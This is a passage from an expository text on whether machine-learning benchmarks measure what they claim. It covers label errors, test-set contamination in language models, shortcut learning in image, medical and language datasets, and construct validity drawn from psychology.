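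The correction is probably too large. Different annotation projects labelled the two sets, and the project for the new pictures may have accepted more answers. An earlier study cited in the paper examined 1,000 pictures from each set and found several valid labels in 30.0 per cent of the originals and 34.4 per cent of the new ones. If those figures are more accurate, clutter can explain only a small part of the drop. Noisy matching has better support as an explanation, particularly because the experiment with fewer workers changed the gap in the predicted direction.

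### Recovered digits and contest results

A cleaner test for overfitting would use pictures that the original makers had set aside and nobody had seen. MNIST, a 1994 collection of handwritten digits, nearly provided one. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost digits from the government archive they came from, using two paragraphs in an old paper and an unusual image-resizing routine that survived in old software. They checked their method by matching its output to the published training digits almost pixel for pixel.

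The table shows the share of digits that several methods got wrong after training on the original MNIST training set.

| Method | Official test digits (%) | Recovered digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
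| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best model tested, a combination of networks | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every error rate rose by less than half a percentage point. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places in the ranking, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. Overfitting may explain some of the rise. The nearest-neighbour method, which has very little to tune, made 8 per cent more errors on the recovered digits, while the others made 22 to 43 per cent more. The comparison is imperfect because only 48 people wrote almost half of the official test digits, and their writing was unusually clean.

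Yadav and Bottou explain why a ranking of classifiers can hold up on new data even when their scores don't. When two classifiers are compared, all that matters is the examples on which they disagree, as with the two methods tested on JAFFE. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The first misses 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second misses 10 that the first gets right. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2 per cent error rate is half a percentage point, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two. The calculation assumes that researchers planned all the comparisons in advance, which they rarely do, but it shows how much stronger paired comparisons are than separate estimates of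 each error rate.

Kaggle's contests provide evidence from beyond image classification. During a contest, participants see their scores on one part of the test data, and the final ranking depends on another part that the organisers use only once. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared results on the two parts in 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Participants competed for prize money and could submit many times, so this is strong evidence that ordinary tuning seldom causes much overfitting.

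One exception was a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, where the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that the gains did not appear on the hidden data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which scores AI agents on old Kaggle contests, uses the private rankings because its makers found that submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones.

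The image experiments covered so far kept the kind of data roughly the same. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately as different from it as possible. When they trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over earlier designs were similar in relative size. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the comparison covers six designs. A random ordering of six would match a given ranking about once in 720 tries, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

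That result concerns model designs, which researchers can retrain on new data. A network already trained on ImageNet may still do badly elsewhere. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt tested such networks on pictures found by searching captions, and accuracy was significantly lower than on ImageNet. They argue that ImageNet's workers favoured stereotypical examples because they looked at each picture before accepting it, whereas searching captions lets in more variety.

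### When the recorded label is wrong

New pictures don't help if the labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. They used a program to flag suspicious labels, which people then checked. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures on which most papers report their results. The best models of that time differed by much less than six percentage points.

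ImageNet also has labels that are correct but arbitrary. For example, it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and it gives a cluttered scene only one label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, therefore relabelled the validation set. They collected possible labels from the original set and from the predictions of six models. Where the models and the original label didn't all agree, five people judged each possible label. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team discarded the other 3,163 pictures because they had no labels left.

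They then compared old and new scores for a range of models. Each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Roughly half of each gain among the stronger models therefore disappeared when a model could get credit for any correct answer. Testing on fresh CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures could not have revealed this, because those pictures had the same kind of labels as the originals.

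Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the official ImageNet label if it knew every valid label for a picture and picked one at random. For pictures officially labelled "desktop computer", it would match 29.9 per cent of the time, because most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. The best models matched 71.1 per cent of the time, apparently because they had learned which of several correct labels the labelling process tended to produce.

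Some of that skill may be legitimate. Searches for pictures of desktop computers tend to return ones in which the computer is prominent, and a model that names the most prominent object isn't merely exploiting a quirk. VGG16, an older network, also scored 60.0 per cent on this class, so the skill wasn't limited to newer models. But on several other classes, only the newer models beat the random choice. Together with the smaller gains on the new labels, this is good evidence that late progress on ImageNet consisted partly of fitting its labels. Similarly, a program can't score above 81 per cent on the six emotions in JAFFE without contradicting what observers saw.

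Reviewers had reason to distrust the official labels by then. When a strong model disagreed with the original label and only one was right according to the new labels, it was more often the model. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts later examined the remaining mistakes of top classifiers and found that nearly half were valid answers.

### Test questions in the training data

A language model can learn a benchmark's answers during training, whereas an image researcher who reuses a test set gets only scores from it. Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions, often with solutions. Contamination is the presence of test examples, or close copies of them, in the training data.

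A simple calculation shows its effect. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and would answer the rest with its real accuracy $a$. Its score is

$$c+(1-c)a.$$

If a model's real accuracy is 70 per cent and it has memorised a fifth of the test, it scores 76 per cent. If its real accuracy is 95 per cent, the same memorisation adds only one point. Contamination therefore distorts the scores of middling models more than those of very strong ones, where it is hard to see.

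Developers can look for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't do it because companies keep their training data secret. Outsiders can instead check whether a model assigns a much higher probability to the exact wording of a test question than to an equally natural rewording, or whether it can complete a question from its first few words. A positive result is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but a negative result proves little because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

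The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describes GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. The leading models lost little or nothing, but they were already solving nearly all such problems, so by the calculation above, even considerable memorisation would have been hard to detect.

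GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest because arithmetic at this level no longer challenges leading models. Mathematics contests have harder questions, and their organisers write new ones every year. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contest problems soon after publication and found strong signs of contamination in results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. But the best models also did very well on harder contests from 2025, which they could not have memorised in the same way, so they had real ability even though contamination had inflated some scores.

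Testing on fresh questions doesn't reveal every kind of preparation. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a range of evidence that developers increasingly choose training data that resembles benchmark tasks. A model trained on a million arithmetic problems may do as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K without having seen either. Its score then accurately measures how well it solves such problems, but can make it look better at mathematics in general than a less specialised rival. Such training also complicates comparisons over time. König and colleagues point out that a newer model's lead may come from this data even when its developers credit its design.

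### Hidden and renewed tests

An organiser can keep the test data secret, as Kaggle does for its final rankings. This stops people from tuning on the data and keeps the answers off the web. It works best when the organiser uses the data only once, because participants can adapt to every score the organiser reveals.

Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find. Beyer and colleagues could correct ImageNet's validation labels only because the pictures and labels were public. With a hidden test, everyone else has to trust the organiser to have written good questions and marked the answers fairly. Testing a commercial language model also usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, so the test stays secret only if the company doesn't keep the questions for training.

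Hidden tests also tend to be small, because labeling costs money and few people will ever use the labels. *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper on a benchmark for search engines, compares the benchmark's public ranking with results on 45 private queries. The top system on the 5,793 public queries ranked about third or fourth on the private ones. This could be a sign of overfitting, but with only 45 queries the order near the top is very uncertain.

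The other remedy is to replace the questions regularly. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, takes its questions from recent sources and scores the answers against objective solutions. Old questions can be published once they are replaced, so outsiders can check them for errors. The main drawback is the continual work of writing and checking questions. A test that draws on recent material can also cover only subjects in which suitable material keeps appearing.

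Scores from different editions are also hard to compare. On ImageNet, a small change in how people selected the pictures changed accuracy by 14 points, more than many real improvements. If a model scores 70 per cent on the March questions and its successor scores 74 on the June ones, the June questions may just have been easier. The organiser needs to run several of the same models on both editions to measure the change in difficulty. This adds expense and can't be done with an old model that a company has withdrawn.

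Models can also reach the top of the scale on a renewed benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could no longer separate the leading models well. The problem affected 54.5 per cent of benchmarks more than five years old, but also 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old. New questions therefore have to be harder as well as different, which makes successive editions even more difficult to compare.

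For language models, it is probably best to combine the two remedies by keeping each edition secret while it is in use and publishing it afterwards. An image benchmark may need neither remedy if its users only want to know which of two designs is better, since the old rankings have held up well. The extra expense is easier to justify when somebody needs the score itself, for example to decide whether a model makes few enough errors to use.

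## How can a model score well without learning the task?

A model can score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label within a dataset but is not part of the target problem. For example, if nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, a model can find most of them by detecting grass. Testing it on new pictures from the same source would not reveal the shortcut, because nearly all of those cows would be on grass too.

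### Sheep in meadows, goats on rocks

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 photographs, half of sheep and half of goats, to build a program that tells the two apart. Most of the sheep are in meadows and most of the goats are on rocky hillsides, so a rule that uses only the background is right for 95 per cent of the photographs. A rule that uses only the animal is right for 92 per cent, because some animals are distant or half hidden.

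If the researcher sets aside 1,000 pictures at random for testing, the background will also match the label in about 950 of them, so the background rule will rank first on the benchmark. On farms where both animals graze everywhere, the background rule scores only 50 per cent, while the animal rule still scores 92 per cent.

A real model may use both cues. If it follows the background on a random share $w$ of the pictures and the animal on the rest, its expected accuracy is

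$$wq+(1-w)\times 0.92,$$

where $q$ is the share of pictures in which the background agrees with the label. Within the dataset $q$ is 0.95, and raising $w$ from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 92 to 95 per cent. On the mixed farms $q$ is 0.5, and the same change cuts the score from 92 to 50. A test score of 94 per cent could come from a model that follows the background two-thirds of the time and would score 64 per cent on those farms. It could equally come from a model that is better at recognising the animals and would still score 94.

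Training adjusts the model to make fewer errors on the training pictures, so it favours the background rule, which makes fewer errors there than the animal rule. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the background rule is right in about 62 per cent of the cases where they disagree.

The test set contains about 50 pictures of sheep on rocks or goats in meadows. The background rule gets all of these wrong and the animal rule gets about 46 right, so a researcher who scored these pictures separately would see the difference. But the researcher would first have to suspect the background. If the background matched the label in every picture, no test on this collection could distinguish the two rules.

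*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of rule that a model can learn. Some rules work only on the training examples and fail on an ordinary test set. Shortcuts also work on the test set, because its examples come from the same source as the training examples, but they fail on examples that differ systematically. The intended rule works on all of these examples.

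In one demonstration, researchers trained a small neural network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement but did no better than guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned to tell the shapes apart by where they were, not what they looked like. A convolutional network couldn't have taken this shortcut, because its design prevents it from relying on position in that way. The shortcuts a model learns therefore depend on its design as well as its data.

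Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. They describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were really smelling the paint. Their advice is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but showing that a shortcut would explain the score doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Which dataset did this picture come from?

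*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested whether a program could tell which dataset a photograph came from. The researchers took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to name the source. It was right 39 per cent of the time on new pictures, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. Some collections focused on different subjects, such as city scenes or single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only pictures of cars, cropped from five collections. The classifier scored 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The car pictures differed between collections; one had mostly side views, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

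Differences between image collections can affect how well a program recognizes ordinary objects. Torralba and Efros trained programs on each of six collections to find pictures containing cars. They measured average precision, which is high when a program ranks the pictures with cars above the others. The mean score was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones.

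Switching to another dataset can also make the task easier. A model trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7 there but averaged 33.9 on five other datasets, two of which were easy. A score on another dataset therefore reflects how difficult its pictures are as well as any shortcuts the model has learned.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test with much larger collections that were built to be varied. A modern network trained on a million pictures from each of three collections named the source of new pictures correctly 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine-learning backgrounds averaged 45.4 per cent, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

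Traces of file compression or colour processing are unlikely to be the main explanation for the network's accuracy. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise or shrank them before training and testing, and accuracy was still 68.4 per cent at 32 by 32 pixels. When they divided one collection at random into three pretend datasets, the network did no better than guessing on new pictures. The volunteers had noticed real differences in content, such as people and scenery in one collection and products on white backgrounds in another.

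Networks have improved since 2011, so the rise doesn't show that datasets have become more biased. But making collections larger and more varied evidently hasn't removed the differences between them. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a follow-up, tried to identify which objects and concepts each collection covers. Researchers now use the naming test in many fields, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists examples from emotion-recognition datasets, brain scans and text.

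A recognisable source isn't harmful in itself. It becomes a shortcut when the source also predicts the label.

### Signs of the hospital

One example involves a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

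A network could correctly identify the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai pictures. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Most parts of the picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

To measure how well a program detected pneumonia, the team used the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen picture with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program 1. Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai picture one score and every NIH picture a lower one. If $p$ is the share of the pneumonia pictures that come from Mount Sinai, $n$ is the corresponding share of the other pictures, and ties count as half, then

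$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1+p-n}{2}.$$

In the full NIH and Mount Sinai collections, $p$ is about 0.915 and $n$ is about 0.201, which gives a score of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. A program can therefore get a seemingly good score without examining the lungs.

A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on test images from the two combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, so telling the hospitals apart accounted for much of its advantage on the combined set. On images from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

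A lower score at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because the patients and the labels may also differ. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, counted X-rays on which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent but varied the rate at each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from them and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

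This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict the disease. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those pictures showed pneumonia, but the gap of 0.258 is too large to be due to chance.

### Answering without the premise

Another way to look for shortcuts is to remove information that the task should require. In natural language inference, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to do this reliably from the hypothesis alone.

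In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. It scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.3 per cent. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it scored about 53 per cent against a baseline of about 35 per cent.

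The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, online workers read a premise and wrote one sentence of each kind. To contradict the premise, they often added a word such as "nobody" or said that somebody was sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from it, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or left out a number. For the neutral sentence, they often invented a purpose. The example in the instructions used several of these methods, which may have encouraged workers to do the same.

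Other datasets had the same problem as SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a comparison in which, on six of ten datasets, classifiers that received only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer.

This test shows that a dataset contains clues, but not how much a model given both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested three models that used both sentences, scoring them separately on the pairs their simple classifier had got right (easy) and wrong (hard). The best model scored 93.4 per cent on the easy pairs and 72.7 on the hard ones, which is still about twice what guessing would give. The gap suggests that it used some of the same clues, although the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. In *AmericasNLI* (2021), a similar benchmark for languages with little training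 data, most classifiers also beat chance without the premise, but nearly all the models did better with it.

Researchers can instead train a model on both sentences and remove the premise only during the test. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did this on MultiNLI, and the accuracy of three strong language models fell to about 35 per cent, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The paper takes this as a sign that the models weren't using clues in the remaining sentence. That conclusion is too generous to the models, because a model trained with premises may behave oddly without one and still use the clues when it has both sentences.

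### Sentences that break the rule

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can write examples on which it gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assumed a hypothesis followed whenever all its words appeared in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

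A narrower version of the rule applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 1,274 pairs in MultiNLI's training data that supported this version and 72 that contradicted it, so it was right about 95 per cent of the time, like the background in the pictures of sheep and goats.

The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which break one of three shortcut rules. Four models that had done well on MultiNLI were right on almost all the pairs that followed the rules. They scored below 10 per cent on most of the pairs that broke the rules, where guessing would give 50. BERT, the strongest of the four, had scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI but got none of the pairs right in which the subject and object had changed places.

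The sentences were somewhat hard but fair. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent, and online workers averaged 76. The workers did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the correct answer, so their mistakes did not come from following the rules.

A low score on HANS is good evidence that a model follows something like the suspected rule, but a high score shows only that it avoids that rule on the kinds of sentences HANS contains. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But when they left out the pairs in which the hypothesis did follow from a passive premise, BERT scored zero on pairs of that kind. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a hypothesis never follows from a passive premise.

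### X-ray questions without the X-ray

Many recent benchmarks ask questions about pictures, and the wording of the questions can give away the answers. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, after removing all the images. On test questions it had not trained on, the model beat every leading image-and-text model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

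Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because the original language model came out about nine months before the benchmark. The questions themselves must contain strong clues. But the comparison doesn't show that the leading models used those clues. It was also unfair to the radiologists, who hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models from late 2025 without any special training. On six benchmarks, the models' accuracy without the images averaged 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy with them. These ratios are somewhat misleading because they include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8 per cent correctly without the images and 61.5 per cent with them, a ratio of 71 per cent. If guessing among five options gives 20 per cent, the model still kept about 57 per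 cent of its advantage over guessing without the images, which is a lot for a benchmark that is supposed to test vision.

GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the team told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark makers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some that it can answer without the image.

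Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the competing models answers correctly without its image. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell to 15.4 per cent, less than random guessing would give. The method probably removes too much, because it discards questions the models guessed correctly by luck as well as questions that contain real clues. The remaining questions are ones on which the models already tend to choose a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks they cleaned, while the other two models changed places on two of them.

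Swapping the image is a better test of whether a model uses it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems whether an X-ray showed a particular condition, then replaced it with another patient's. A system that uses the medical evidence should change its answer if the correct answer changes, and otherwise keep it. Four systems did this to some extent, changing 48 to 60 per cent of their correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, and 18 to 26 per cent when it did not.

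Another system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes whatever the picture showed. It scored 47.9 per cent over the full set of 2,548 questions. A language model that received no images scored 55.3 per cent, and always answering no would have scored 52.0 per cent.

Swapping in a different patient's X-ray showed that both Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B used the image. The results of removing the X-ray were harder to interpret on their own, because Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of the questions about conditions, while Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64 per cent of its earlier correct answers. But swapping can't show that a system uses the right part of the image, since a different patient's X-ray may also differ in irrelevant ways that happen to correlate with the disease.

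On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored 50 to 73 per cent. Doctors may still have a clear advantage when the answers can't be guessed from the wording.

Benchmark makers can also balance the questions from the start. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), each input appears equally often with either answer, so a system that receives only the written report, or only the scores for findings in the image, gets exactly 50 per cent. A crude program still got 75.6 per cent by checking whether the report mentioned no findings while some score was high. On a harder subset, where this trick seldom worked, the program got 56.3 per cent and the main model got 98.3. This trick therefore can't explain the model's success, but another might.

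### When a shortcut is good evidence

Some features that researchers call shortcuts are legitimate evidence. Cows do spend much of their time on grass, and people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge both points and write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A classifier can also have too little context, which was Lyons's complaint about expression classifiers.

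In the sheep and goats example, the background rule is more accurate than the animal rule wherever the background agrees with the label more than 92 per cent of the time. If that remains true on a particular farm, the farmer has good reason to use the background rule. Anyone who objects to the shortcut is then predicting that the pattern will not last, and somebody can check that on the farm. But the rule still misses every goat that wanders into the meadow, and those may be the goats the farmer most wants to find.

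A patient's hospital can be useful evidence in the same way. If a program served only Mount Sinai and the NIH, and their pneumonia rates didn't change, knowing the hospital would improve its estimate of each patient's risk. But it wouldn't help a radiologist at Mount Sinai decide which patient to examine first, because all the patients there share the same hospital. The relevant AUC for that decision is 0.805, not 0.931.

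A feature can also be linked to a disease at every hospital without being useful for diagnosing it. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in the NIH's X-rays of the condition. A program that had learned to detect the tubes might score well at any hospital, since doctors use them everywhere, but it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Testing it only on X-rays taken before treatment would reveal this problem.

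## Do benchmarks measure what their names say?

A benchmark can be free of shortcuts and contamination and still have a misleading name. A model that solves every problem in GSM8K by working it out has shown that it can do school arithmetic. Calling the result a score for "reasoning" is a further claim, which benchmark makers often don't check. When researchers do check, they sometimes find that two tests with the same name rank models quite differently.

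### Measuring what nobody can observe

The tools for checking such claims come from psychology. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what should be investigated about a psychological test before it was published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), by two of its members, sets out the committee's main new idea and is still the standard reference.

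An employer who uses a test with wooden blocks to select factory workers can check it by waiting a year and seeing whether the high scorers do better work. A quality such as proneness to anxiety has no single outcome to compare the scores with. Cronbach and Meehl called such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that we assume people have and expect their test results to reflect.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students mind failing too. If the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, the results fit anxiety and count against ambition. A claim about a construct therefore depends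 on a set of expected relationships, which they call a nomological network.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued, in *Validity* (1987), that construct validity is the only kind of validity and that the other supposed kinds are types of evidence for it. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) adds that validity is a matter of degree and can change with new findings. So nobody can certify a benchmark as permanently valid.

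Four kinds of evidence matter most for judging whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. Content evidence shows that the questions cover that ability. To collect it, someone must define what the ability includes and sample questions from all of it. Convergent evidence shows that the scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Discriminant evidence shows that they agree less with measures of different abilities. Predictive evidence shows that the scores predict something outside the test, such as how often programmers accept a model's corrections.

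Suppose a researcher runs many models on two reasoning tests, one of logic puzzles and one of planning problems, and two bias tests, a quiz and a story-writing task. The puzzles and the quiz are multiple-choice, and the other two tests require written answers. A higher score on a bias test means less bias. The invented correlations below show two possible outcomes.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Result A | Result B |
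|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and planning | Reasoning | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Bias quiz and bias stories | Bias | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Puzzles and bias quiz | Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Planning and bias stories | Written answers | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Puzzles and bias stories | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Planning and bias quiz | Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In result A, scores on tests with the same name agree and scores on tests with different names mostly don't, so the names look reasonable. In result B, answer format predicts agreement much better than the name does. In that case, a model's score on the bias quiz reflects how it handles multiple-choice questions more than it reflects the model's bias.

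Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of the variation in scores reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If we define creativity as independent of knowledge, at least $0.40^2$, or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a practical task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is $0.60^2$, or 36 per cent. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. Reporting this wide range is more honest than declaring the test valid.

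### Care costs and care needs

Computer scientists have usually tested a program by how well it predicts the recorded labels of new examples. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that this doesn't test how well the labels capture the construct, the concept they are meant to measure. They proposed that computer scientists use methods from the social sciences to examine this.

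Some American healthcare programs select patients for extra care by predicting who will cost the most to treat, on the assumption that these patients have the greatest needs. Such a program could predict costs very accurately and still misjudge needs, because costs also depend on access to care. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs. Only 18 per cent of the patients that one program selected were Black, although large racial differences in health would lead us to expect a higher share. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed in health. A test of how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed these disparities.

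Jacobs and Wallach also explain why agreement between tests can be misleading. Two programs that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending may both treat arrests as a record of crimes. Their scores will tend to agree, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Convergent evidence is therefore only as good as the other measure used in the comparison.

Researchers have since applied this approach to other measurements in machine learning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), for example, uses it to examine the practice of having one language model grade another's answers.

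### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the most famous benchmarks of the time. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite dataset can represent a general ability such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding", just as no museum can hold everything.

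One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its makers took the classes from WordNet, an English dictionary database built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, about 45 per cent of the pictures whose country of origin researchers could identify came from the United States, and about 1 per cent each came from China and India.

The other case was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its successor SuperGLUE, each a set of English-language tasks with a combined score. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and chose among them mainly on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats. The eight or nine final tasks all used single sentences or pairs of sentences. They did not systematically cover the skills that language understanding requires, and they mixed knowledge of English with knowledge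 of the world. In January 2021 Microsoft nevertheless called a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI".

The criticism of how GLUE's makers chose the tasks is convincing. The argument that no finite set of tasks can measure general ability is weaker, because every test is finite and a sample can represent something much larger. A few thousand voters can represent a country if a pollster picks them at random from a list of all the voters. But nobody has such a list of language understanding tasks, so nobody can say how GLUE's tasks relate to the ones it leaves out. A wider collection of tasks would still be better evidence of general ability than a narrow one, even if it could never be complete.

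Raji and colleagues still recommend benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated setting, such as the earlier ones for speech recognition and translation. They suggest exploring broader abilities with other methods, including test questions that systematically cover known difficulties, analysis of a system's errors, and experiments that remove one component of the system at a time.

### What 445 papers reported

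Raji and colleagues discussed a few prominent examples. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues wanted to know how common the problems are. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

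One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each article: what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, how its makers defined that ability, where the test items came from, how the benchmark was scored and what its makers concluded. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the result.

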